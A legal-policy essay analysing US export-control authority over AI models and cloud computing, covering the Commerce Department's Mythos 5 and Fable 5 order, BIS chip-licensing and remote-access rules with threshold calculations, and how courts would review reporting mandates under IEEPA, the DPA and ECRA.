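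Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against the broadest view, which is that access itself is an export. BIS explained in 2016 that technology is released only when someone's access actually reveals it, not when access is theoretical or potential. A Fable user sees only the model's replies, not its weights, design or source code.

According to the essay, Commerce will probably respond by pointing to distillation, in which a developer asks a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the export rules already deal with a similar problem in ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its runnable version, yet giving a foreign person in the United States only the runnable version is not a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility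 of distillation should make every conversation with a model a deemed export.

As the essay suggests, Anthropic might also have invoked an exemption for software that its owner has published widely. This argument is weaker because Anthropic lets the public use its models but keeps the weights secret.

#### How the dispute ended

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations without a license. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he noted in his letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards for the models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that he then withdrew the controls completely, saying that BIS had evaluated the remaining risk of diversion. Both models were available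 again on July 1.

In the meantime, Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. Legion claimed that the order went beyond ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). By withdrawing the controls, Commerce removed most of what Legion wanted the court to undo, which makes a ruling on the access theory less likely.

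The letter still influenced other companies. On the day of the partial reprieve, OpenAI said it was limiting the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad release in July. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. He points out that the administration's supposedly voluntary framework for new models is still unpublished, so outsiders do not know which models it covers.

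Conner had set out the legal objection in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He argued that the President had taken control of model releases without explicit authority from Congress, less than two weeks after signing an order that disclaimed any mandatory license. He accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, and objected mainly to the secrecy and lack of standards. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* makes a more technical criticism. It argues that export controls can reach AI by targeting defined end uses, such as weapons development, but that BIS did not tie this order to any such use.

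The episode is better evidence of Commerce's bargaining power than of its legal authority. A company that faces criminal penalties and needs its product back within days has good reason to negotiate. A cloud provider that depends on BIS for chip licenses might also agree to report on its customers without asking a court whether BIS could require the reports.

### Two readings of the act

Under the narrow reading, ECRA leaves services out unless they appear on the list of controlled activities. Congress wrote that an item "means" a commodity, software or technology, which is a complete definition. It then listed the subjects on which the government may control what Americans do even when no item moves. That list would be largely unnecessary if every service to a foreigner were already an export. BIS held this view of computing for 17 years, and in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access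 Security Act to give it authority over remote access. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as a sign that existing law does not give BIS that authority.

The text also offers some support for the broad reading. Congress wrote that an export "includes" shipments and releases, so the definition may be open to additions. It called for controls flexible enough to meet new threats in the act's statement of policy. It also wrote that the President should regulate the release of critical technologies to foreign persons "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction". A government lawyer could argue that this phrase was meant for cases like cloud computing, where a foreign company benefits from a controlled chip without taking delivery of it.

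The narrow reading is stronger for chip rental. A statement of policy can help a court interpret an unclear provision, but it does not create a power, and the phrase about transactions still refers to releasing technology. Even if the word "export" is open to interpretation, the act applies it to an item. The government would also need more than the theory it used against Anthropic. A user might learn something from a model's answers that counts as controlled technology, but a customer that rents an H100 gets back the results of its own program and learns almost nothing about how to make the chip.

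BIS could withdraw its cloud opinions at any time, but it would still need statutory authority to control the rental itself. Its legal authority is much stronger when it attaches conditions to the chips, which are plainly items, and it took that approach in the remote-access rule of November 2026.

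## Reports obtained through controls on chips

A company that needs a license to export AI chips has to describe the sale to BIS first, and BIS can withhold approval until it knows who will use the chips. This gives the government an indirect way to learn about cloud customers. BIS does not have to argue that renting out computing power is an export, because it is regulating the chip. The seller asks the data center operator about its customers, and the operator asks the customers about themselves. They all have a reason to answer, because the operator cannot get the chips otherwise.

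The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can approve a chip sale on condition that the operator keeps certain records or files reports, and it can require a new license if the operator later uses the chips for a different purpose. An operator that ignores these demands may struggle to buy its next generation of hardware. Since January 2025, BIS has used this leverage in three rules: the AI Diffusion Rule (which it never enforced), a rule on chip sales to China, and the remote-access rule of November 2026.

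### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), exports to the top tier would need no license. BIS would presume approval of licenses for the middle tier and denial for the bottom tier, which included China. BIS also intended the rule to limit China's use of data centers in other countries.

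The rule offered countries and companies in the middle tier access to the large clusters of chips needed to train advanced models if they accepted safety and security measures, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes. A data center operator could apply to become a "validated end user". BIS would vet the operator once and then let it receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. Companies based in the United States or a close ally could seek a "universal" authorization covering many countries, while companies based in most other places could seek a "national" one for a single country. The holder of a universal authorization could place up to a quarter of its AI computing power outside the United States and its close allies, with no more than 7% in any one country.

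BIS could not have enforced those shares without regular figures on how many chips each company had and where it kept them. The authorizations would therefore have given the government fairly good information about the size and location of large clusters abroad. They would have revealed much less about what anyone was training on those clusters, since an operator could comply with a limit on chips without knowing the size of any training run.

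Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations, and Morrison Foerster notes that this left companies unsure about parts of the rule that had only restated earlier BIS guidance. BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026, including the control-list entry for model weights.

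### Selling chips to China on conditions

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship H200 chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect on January 15. BIS now reviews license applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming it will deny them. The policy covers the H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips, provided they are already on sale in the United States.

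According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), license applicants must make certifications about supply in the United States, independent testing there, and safeguards covering customer identity and remote access. Chips that enter the country for testing would presumably also incur a 25% tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

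The remote-access conditions come close to requiring a customer report. A Chinese cloud company that wants to buy 5,000 H200s and rent them out has to vet its own customers, and the exporter has to identify certain remote users to BIS, as Morgan Lewis explained. BIS therefore has those users' names before the chips leave the United States and can reject the sale because of one of them.

However, the list may be incomplete. The Chinese company wants the chips and the exporter wants the sale, so neither has much incentive to look hard for a customer that would lead BIS to reject the application. If the cloud company signs a new customer a month after delivery, BIS may not learn about it unless the license requires updates. BIS also can't tell from a customer's name whether that customer will train a large model or run a shopping website.

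### The headquarters test

A separate restriction applies to Chinese companies abroad. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. D:5 is the export rules' term for countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that BIS's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule left some doubt about this requirement, which the guidance of May 31, 2026, removed.

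The guidance was less strict for data centers that already had chips. "[U]ntil further notice from BIS", it did not require genuine operators that otherwise followed the export rules to stop using or servicing their chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

The headquarters test did not stop the same companies from renting chips that they could not buy.

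### Who needs a license under section 744.24

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed most of that gap on November 19, 2026, by adding section 744.24 to the export rules. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce relied on ECRA to issue the 132-page rule without taking comments first. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, and Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never seen such an arrangement.

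Section 744.24 is an end-use control, so the license requirement depends on how someone will use the chips, wherever they go. A seller needs a license if, at the time of the transaction, it has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing power to or for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the export rules' measure of a chip's computing power. BIS will review applications case by case.

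The control covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Most of these chips are made in Asia, but BIS claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, and the new rule keeps that claim's worldwide scope. A server maker in Taiwan that sells to a data center in Malaysia may therefore need an American license. The export rules often don't apply to foreign-made products if American parts make up only a small share of their value. Section 744.24 removes this exemption, so a company cannot avoid the control by building American chips into a foreign server.

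#### What a seller or operator has to find out

"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning here as in the 2024 cloud proposal. The rule also requires data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on each customer and check whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls the customer, even indirectly. A seller that ships 5,000 chips to a new data center company in Johor without asking who its customers are would be taking a serious risk.

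The test settles some of the cases that were difficult under IEEPA. A Delaware company with a parent in Shanghai counts, because the location of the parent's headquarters is enough. So does a Chinese company that rents through a reseller in Singapore, because the rule covers "direct or indirect" access. A start-up in Singapore with a 30% Chinese shareholder ordinarily does not count, because a minority stake does not usually make the shareholder the ultimate parent. The operator should discover the shareholder during its checks, but the information then stays in its files unless BIS asks for it.

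#### Linked data centers

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several of its sites, because Section 744.24 adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. The firm expects companies to comment on how the total should be calculated, and suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

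It is less certain that the definition covers two unrelated operators whose sites a customer has joined with its own software. Neither operator would necessarily know about the other, so each might lack the knowledge the rule requires. This arrangement would be awkward for training one model, because the sites would have to exchange updates constantly, but easy for work that splits into independent pieces, such as answering users' questions or generating training data.

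#### Commercial recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. BIS decided that these do not pose the same national security threat. The exception spares many ordinary businesses, but it depends on the purpose of the computing, which operators have trouble checking. Companies train recommender systems on the same kinds of chips as language models. A Chinese social media company could use 3,000 rented chips for recommendations in March and for a language model in April, with no change in the number of chips on its invoice. An operator relying on the exception would be wise to get the customer's purpose in writing and ask again periodically.

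### How much computing power the threshold allows

To find a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,824 TPP

On 8-bit numbers the chip is about twice as fast and the numbers are half as long, so multiplying speed by bit length gives nearly the same result. This measure avoids a problem with the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110, which did not specify a precision.

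The number of H100s at the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

A customer therefore exceeds the threshold with 759 H100s, which fit in 95 eight-chip nodes. At the 40% utilization assumed earlier, the time those chips need for a training run of 10^25 operations is:

10^25 ÷ (759 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40) ≈ 33.3 million seconds, or about 385 days

A run of 10^26 operations would take ten times as long. Larger clusters finish sooner:

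| H100s rented | Combined TPP | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 759 | 12 million | 385 days | 10.6 years |
| 3,250 | 51 million | 90 days | 2.5 years |
| 32,500 | 514 million | 9 days | 90 days |

A customer with newer chips needs fewer of them to reach 12,000,000 TPP, but the times in the first row stay about the same because the threshold fixes the total computing power. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve those times.

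The threshold is low for a rule about frontier training, at less than a hundredth of the cluster size that Order 14110 would have made companies report. A Chinese laboratory would need about 43 times the threshold to complete a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, so it could not plausibly stay below it at a single data center. The threshold is probably this low in large part because BIS also wants to restrict the running of advanced models, which takes far fewer chips than training them.

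A threshold based on capacity is also easy to apply. The operator counts the chips it has promised to the customer and does not have to estimate utilization or wait to see how long a run lasts. But the threshold treats very different customers alike. A company that rents 800 chips for a week and one that rents them for three years both exceed it, although the second can do more than 150 times as much computing.

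### New customers and existing ones

A data center may acquire its first Chinese customer after the chips have been shipped. Suppose a Malaysian operator receives 4,000 H100s under a license in January 2027, when it rents only to local banks. In June it agrees to rent 1,000 of them, with a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, to a Singapore company whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai. The operator now needs its own license before the service starts, whether or not it took part in the original export. If it rents the company 700 chips instead, the section does not apply and BIS may never learn of the deal.

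BIS treats the new arrangement as a transfer within Malaysia. This has a reasonable legal basis, because ECRA defines an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use. An operator could object that the use has not changed, since it rented out computing power in January and still does in June. BIS could answer that an end use includes the purpose the chips serve, and that training models for a Chinese laboratory is a different purpose from running a bank's software. BIS has the better argument, particularly because ECRA expressly directs the government to identify end uses that threaten national security. But its argument is weaker when the new Chinese customer does the same kind of work as the old customer.

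Services that began before November 19, 2026, are a harder problem. If a data center was already serving a Chinese laboratory and continues to do so, no one ships a chip and the chips' use does not change. The rule gives such operators 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they will "face future export restrictions". Unlike a fine for breaking the law, this threat appears to rely on BIS's control over future shipments to influence how operators use chips they already have. It will work best on operators that plan to expand, because those with no plans to buy more American hardware have much less to lose.

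Customers began delaying or canceling AI cloud business before the deadline. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of data from the research firm of that name, puts the total since the rule at $12.58 billion. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may train models at home and run them overseas. If they do, the American government will know less about their training, because the work will move from operators that need American licenses to data centers inside China, many of which will use chips that BIS does not control.

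### Monthly reports in five countries

The regular reporting duty in the November rule concerns chip shipments. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted elsewhere. According to SemiAnalysis, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

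Chips destined for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States do not need this license, "provided certain reporting requirements are met". Stan describes the reports as monthly, and Morrison Foerster specifies that the exporter, reexporter or transferor files them. An American cloud company that ships chips from Virginia to its own data center in Johor therefore files the report itself, but if it orders servers from a manufacturer that delivers them directly, the manufacturer files.

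A manufacturer knows how many chips it delivered, when and to which company, but it does not ordinarily know who rents them, and the renters may change many times after delivery. The manufacturer's reports are therefore well suited to checking whether chips that left for Johor arrived there. They would be a poor way to learn about training runs unless BIS also required the manufacturer to question the cloud company every month. The cloud company would prefer to give customer data directly to the government.

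The exemption also stops at the five-country license. If the American company rents more than 758 of its Johor H100s to a Chinese laboratory, section 744.24 applies to it just as it would to a Malaysian operator.

Commerce also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. According to *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026), Singapore responded that it does not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with American officials.

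### What reaches the government

Under section 744.24, companies that want to serve a large Chinese customer send BIS license applications describing the chips, the data center and the customer before the service begins. Companies that do not apply still have to investigate their customers, and BIS can ask for the resulting records when it has reason to. The section itself does not require an operator in either case to tell BIS that a training run has started, how many operations it used or what kind of model it produced.

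BIS could require some of this reporting through license conditions, without a new rule. For example, it might approve 5,000 chips for a Chinese customer only if the operator agreed to report any planned run above 10^25 operations and its chip-hours each month. Such a condition would be the closest that export controls can come to requiring a true training report. An operator that accepted the license would be in a weak position to challenge its terms later.

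However, it would only cover operators that apply. Many will decide that a Chinese customer is not worth the trouble, turn it away and file nothing. BIS will also receive no reports about customers from countries outside D:5 and Macau. The developer in Seoul whose training run would have triggered a report under the 2024 cloud proposal can rent 33,000 chips in Japan without anyone having to tell the US government.

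The biggest gap is inside the United States. When a provider in Virginia buys chips from an American distributor and rents them to a start-up in California, nobody exports anything, so BIS has no license to attach a condition to. A training run on those chips, however large, falls outside the rule.

The same is true if the customer is in Shanghai. BIS describes the new control as covering "overseas data centers", and an in-country transfer under ECRA takes place within a foreign country. A Chinese laboratory that can no longer rent 10,000 chips in Malaysia without a license could try to rent them in Virginia, and section 744.24 would not require the provider to report the rental. The provider would still have to comply with the older controls on weapons and military intelligence. Many American companies would also hesitate to take such a customer now, but the government would be relying on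 their caution. The 2024 cloud proposal would have required a report in this case.

### Whether the rule extends existing controls

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It reasons that exporters already needed a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company in any country, and that such a company gets much the same benefit from using the chips over a network.

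This is a fair description of the policy, since the rule covers the same chips and companies and addresses an obvious way around the earlier restriction, but the legal change is larger. Under the headquarters test, the Chinese company was the buyer or intended recipient of the chips. Under section 744.24, it never receives a chip, and BIS bases the license requirement on what another company will do for the Chinese company. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's 2009 position on cloud computing but does not completely overturn it. BIS can still maintain that computing time is not an export, since the license is for the chip.

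That distinction makes the rule easier to defend than a direct control on cloud services would be. Chips are plainly items under ECRA, and Congress expected BIS to control some items because of their end use. A challenger would have to argue that BIS is using the chip as a pretext to regulate a service, and could cite a bill the House passed in January 2026 to fill what Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) calls a perceived gap in BIS's authorities. The argument has some force, but for new shipments it conflicts with the plain text of the act.

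BIS's legal position is weaker for past projects. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Those projects varied. A seller that delivered chips to a Chinese company's own subsidiary in Malaysia after November 2023 needed a license, and the new rule does not affect that. But an independent operator that bought the chips and rented out time on them could rely on BIS's published view that the service was outside the export rules.

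Two BIS decisions help that operator. In May 2026 BIS allowed genuine data center operators to continue temporarily, and in November it gave existing services 90 days to obtain a license. If BIS had believed the rentals were illegal all along, it would have had little reason to allow them for those 90 days. BIS could reply that it was only avoiding disruption, and that the grace period did not excuse earlier violations. It would have a strong case against an operator that knew a customer was working for Chinese military intelligence, because the restrictions on that support date from 2021. But BIS would be trying to punish conduct that its own advice had permitted if the operator's customer was an ordinary commercial one.

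BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. The 90 days for operators with existing Chinese customers end less than a month later, so many will have to decide whether to apply before they know if BIS will change the rule.

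## How courts treat agencies that stretch old statutes

A data center operator that thinks BIS went too far in November 2026 could sue, as could a cloud provider facing a new reporting duty. Either would argue that Congress never gave officials the power they claimed. The plaintiff's chances would depend heavily on which statute officials used, because judges review rules made under IEEPA and the DPA much more closely than rules made under ECRA.

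### The tariff ruling

The most important recent case on IEEPA is the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then used the act to impose tariffs on imports from all U.S. trading partners. On February 20, 2026, the Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

The government relied on the President's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, said that regulating something ordinarily means controlling it by rules, not taxing it. The government could not identify any federal statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. Roberts added that "regulate" is one of nine verbs in the provision, and that the other eight would be "wasted ink" if it were as broad as the dissent suggested. Justice Kagan, in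 a separate opinion, paired the nine verbs with the 11 kinds of dealing they apply to, which gives 99 possible actions. Apart from the disputed one, none of them raises revenue.

A reporting duty is much easier to defend under this reasoning, because it rests on a separate clause about reports and the first of the nine verbs is "investigate". Past practice would also help the government. One reason the majority gave against the tariffs was that no earlier president had used IEEPA to impose any, whereas Treasury already requires banks to report the property they freeze under the act.

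The ruling also gives both sides new arguments about whether a compulsory report "regulates" anything, a question the TikTok cases left open. Roberts' dictionary definition of "regulate", which includes directing something "by rule or restriction", helps the provider. But his reading of the nine verbs helps the government more, because he treated each as authorizing a distinct action, and Congress listed investigating separately and gave reports their own clause.

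The ruling does not help the government collect reports on purely American customers. Justice Jackson relied on a 1977 Senate report that described the power as covering "property transactions where a foreign interest is involved".

### Loper Bright and independent judgment

For 40 years, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice known as Chevron deference after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs how agencies make rules and how courts review them, requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still find an agency's reading persuasive, particularly if the agency has held it consistently since Congress passed the statute.

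This makes it riskier for an agency to reverse its position. If Commerce announced that renting out a chip was an export, a judge applying *Loper Bright* would give the new view little weight and could treat BIS's 17 years of contrary advice as evidence against it.

*Loper Bright* leaves an agency some freedom where Congress has expressly granted it discretion. Section 705 of the DPA grants the President such discretion over what information to collect. A judge would decide independently what the Act's purposes are, then allow Commerce some latitude in choosing questions that serve them. The main dispute in a lawsuit over a DPA reporting rule would therefore be whether the safety of AI models is among those purposes, and the length of the form would matter much less.

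### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it. Justice Barrett has illustrated this with a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. If the babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, the trip fits the parent's words, but most people would doubt that the parent had agreed to it. The Supreme Court has used similar reasoning to reject the cancellation of $430 billion in student loans and a vaccine mandate for 84 million Americans.

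A cloud reporting duty may be too small for the doctrine to apply. Commerce estimated that its 2024 cloud proposal would cost at most $171.7 million a year, while the cases Roberts cited for comparison involved billions of dollars or more. But political significance also counts, and a challenger would describe the reports as the beginning of federal supervision of AI.

How the major questions doctrine applies to national security is unsettled. In the tariff case, only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it. Roberts refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. He also refused to make one for foreign affairs, but mainly because the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone, and he left open how to treat other powers. Gorsuch accepted that the doctrine may have less force where the President has constitutional authority of his own. Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas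 and Alito, would not apply it to foreign affairs statutes at all. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough to decide the case.

Six of the nine justices would probably not apply the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress, to a rule requiring reports on foreign customers. Three reject the doctrine generally, and Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito reject it in foreign affairs. Those last three accept it in domestic cases, so as many as six justices might apply it to a Defense Production Act (DPA) rule covering American customers. The government would answer that the DPA is a national security statute, but Kavanaugh's opinion relies on an old distinction between internal and external affairs, and a report on a start-up in California looks internal.

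Kavanaugh drew four tests from the Court's earlier cases, and they give mixed results for a DPA rule that requires providers to report all large customers:

- **Is the power new?** Commerce has long used section 705 to survey industries, but it has not used it to make an industry report on its customers indefinitely.
- **How have officials read the statute before?** They have treated it as a broad power to collect information, including in the 2011 survey of telecommunications networks.
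- **Does the subject match the agency's expertise?** BIS studies industrial capacity, so counting chips suits it well. Judging whether a model is dangerous is further from its usual work.
- **Is the language obscure?** It is not, since section 705 expressly mentions reports.

### Nondelegation

A challenger could also argue that a statute is unconstitutional because it gives the executive branch too much of Congress's lawmaking power. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide officials in using the power it gives them. The test is very lenient. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* notes that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935.

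The case that the comment discusses, *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, concerned charges that fund telephone and internet service for places and households that might otherwise go without. SCOTUSblog reports that the Supreme Court upheld the scheme six to three, finding that Congress had sufficiently guided and constrained the agency. The Court pointed to the statute's instructions, such as to make quality services available at affordable rates to rural and low-income consumers (Supreme Court, 2025). Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, concluded that the Court's interest in a stricter test was fading.

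One likely reason is that the justices now have other ways to restrain agencies. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers’ Research* discusses a concurrence in which Kavanaugh wrote that *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine had substantially reduced many of the concerns about broad delegations.

All three statutes would very probably pass the lenient nondelegation test. IEEPA requires a foreign threat and a foreign interest in property, the DPA ties information to the Act's purposes, and ECRA lists at length the policies that export controls should serve. A challenger would do better to use nondelegation as a reason to read a statute narrowly. If section 705 of the DPA let Commerce demand any information about any business that might someday matter to national defense, it would be hard to name a principle limiting that power. A judge could avoid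 that problem by reading the section more narrowly.

### Deference in foreign affairs

The government's favorite precedent is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). Iran had held more than 50 Americans hostage for 14 months. As part of the settlement that freed them, President Reagan suspended Americans' pending claims against Iran in U.S. courts. The Supreme Court found that IEEPA did not authorize the suspension, but upheld it based on the general direction of related legislation and Congress's long acceptance of presidents settling claims with foreign governments.

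The case would offer limited support for a cloud reporting rule. The 1981 Court stressed that it was deciding only the dispute before it, and Roberts called the ruling "exceedingly narrow" when he rejected the government's use of it in the tariff case. Gorsuch added that the President had some independent power to settle claims. Presidents have no comparable history of requiring cloud providers to report on customers. The government could say that gathering intelligence on foreign threats is part of the President's job, but a provider would answer that forcing private companies to supply it regulates commerce, a power the Constitution gives to Congress.

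Judges defer more readily to the government's assessment of a threat than to its reading of a statute. A court would be very reluctant to second-guess a finding that Chinese laboratories were using rented chips to build hacking tools, but it might not defer on what the statute means. In the tariff ruling, Chief Justice Roberts disclaimed any special competence in foreign affairs and still decided for himself what "regulate" meant.

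### The narrow review of export rules

Congress exempted Commerce's functions under ECRA from most of the APA. BIS therefore does not have to take comments before it issues an export rule, and a company generally cannot challenge the rule under the APA. This makes *Loper Bright* much less useful against an export rule, because the Court based the judge's duty of independent review on the APA.

A company can still ask a court to stop an agency from acting *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard such a case is to win. Changji Esquel runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the United States accuses China of using Uyghur forced labor. In 2020 Commerce put the company on the Entity List, a list of foreign parties that generally cannot receive American exports without a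 license. The company denied using forced labor and sued.

Esquel's legal argument was quite good. The provision of ECRA that creates the list refers to one set of policies, which covers weapons, terrorism, hostile military programs and critical infrastructure. Human rights appear in a different part of the act. Esquel argued that Congress had excluded the other policies by naming only that set.

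Judge Katsas, writing for a unanimous panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, set out three requirements. Congress must not have expressly barred all judicial review, the company must have no other way to get its claim reviewed, and the agency must have plainly exceeded its powers by violating a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". An ordinary misreading of a statute is not enough. The court compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a long, desperate throw at the end of a football game.

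Esquel failed on the last requirement. ECRA also lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the act, unless another law prohibits it. Protecting human rights is one of the act's stated aims, so listing the company could help carry out the act, and nothing in the act forbade the listing. The court added that judges owe the executive branch extra deference in foreign affairs.

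BIS could use the same catch-all provision to defend a duty to report on remote users of controlled chips. ECRA's definition of an item leaves out computing services, but it does not prohibit officials from asking about them. A challenger would also get less help from the Remote Access Security Act, the House bill that some lawyers treat as a sign that BIS lacks power over remote access. Esquel had made a similar argument from a pending bill that would have added human rights abuses to the relevant policies. The court answered that the bill might just settle a disputed point, and that later proposals are not a legitimate guide to the meaning of an existing law.

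*Loper Bright* seems unlikely to have weakened the 2022 decision. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), a year after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court stressed how narrow *ultra vires* review is and repeated the football comparison. *Loper Bright* may even have widened the gap between the statutes, because an agency now gets less deference in an ordinary APA case but still gets a great deal in an *ultra vires* one.

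### Liability for a company that provides a service

Eleven days before its Esquel ruling, the D.C. Circuit decided in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022) how far export liability extends to a company that only carries other people's goods. FedEx delivers about 15 million packages a day. In 2017 BIS accused it of 53 violations for carrying civil aircraft parts and equipment to Entity List recipients in France and Pakistan. According to BIS, FedEx's screening software flagged a recipient only if its name exactly matched the name on the list, even when the address was nearly identical. FedEx paid $500,000 and agreed to outside audits. It had already paid $370,000 to settle six earlier charges.

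FedEx then sued, arguing that a company cannot aid and abet a violation it does not know about. The court disagreed. ECRA forbids causing, aiding or abetting a prohibited act. Congress required willfulness for criminal penalties but specified no state of mind for civil ones. Commerce had removed the word "knowingly" from its own regulation in the 1980s, and Congress kept that regulation in force when it passed ECRA. The court therefore allowed strict liability, under which BIS can fine a company without proving that the company knew about the violation.

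BIS could apply the same theory to a cloud company whose service helped someone else break the export rules. Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese laboratory without the required license, and an American company manages the data center's network. BIS could try to fine the American company for aiding the violation even if nobody had told it about the laboratory. FedEx's position was worse in one respect, because it physically moved the goods. BIS would also have to show that the operator had broken the rules, and the remote-access rule applies only to operators that know about the prohibited use.

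BIS faulted FedEx for poor screening, not for failing to report, so the case does not create a duty to report. But it gives service companies a strong reason to find out who their customers are. If BIS adopted a reporting rule, the same provision would matter more, because it also forbids helping someone to omit "any act required" by the regulations. A reseller that hid a customer's identity could then be liable for the provider's missing report. Under its penalty guidelines, BIS may respond to an isolated, good-faith mistake with only a warning letter.

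### Three imagined rules

Suppose Commerce wrote a different reporting rule under each statute, and a company sued before the rule took effect.

| Imagined rule | Who reports | Which customers | How a court would review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-customer rule (IEEPA) | American cloud providers | Foreign customers planning a training run above 10^26 operations | Under the APA, with the judge reading the statute independently |
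| All-customer rule (DPA) | Owners of large clusters in the United States | Every customer renting more than 10,000 H100s or the equivalent | Under the APA, with some latitude where section 705 grants discretion |
| Remote-user rule (ECRA) | Companies that operate advanced AI chips, in any country | Companies based in D:5 countries using more than 12,000,000 TPP | Only for a plain violation of a clear and mandatory limit |

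#### The foreign-customer rule

The government's strongest argument is the text of the reporting clause. At least six of the justices who decided the tariff case would probably not require clearer text.

The provider's strongest argument is that the rule does not fit the cyber emergency. The rule would cover a laboratory in Seoul that trains a weather model or a translation system, which has nothing to do with hacking, because its training run is large. Commerce could answer that large general-purpose models can help hackers whatever their developers intend, and a court would give that assessment some respect. That answer is more convincing for a language model than for a weather model. The government would probably win if it limited the rule to models with plausible hacking abilities, or if the President first declared an emergency about foreign AI development.

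#### The all-customer rule

The government's strongest argument is that section 705 expressly allows it to require reports and that this one measures industrial capacity, the usual subject of a DPA survey. That purpose justifies asking for names, chip counts and contract dates.

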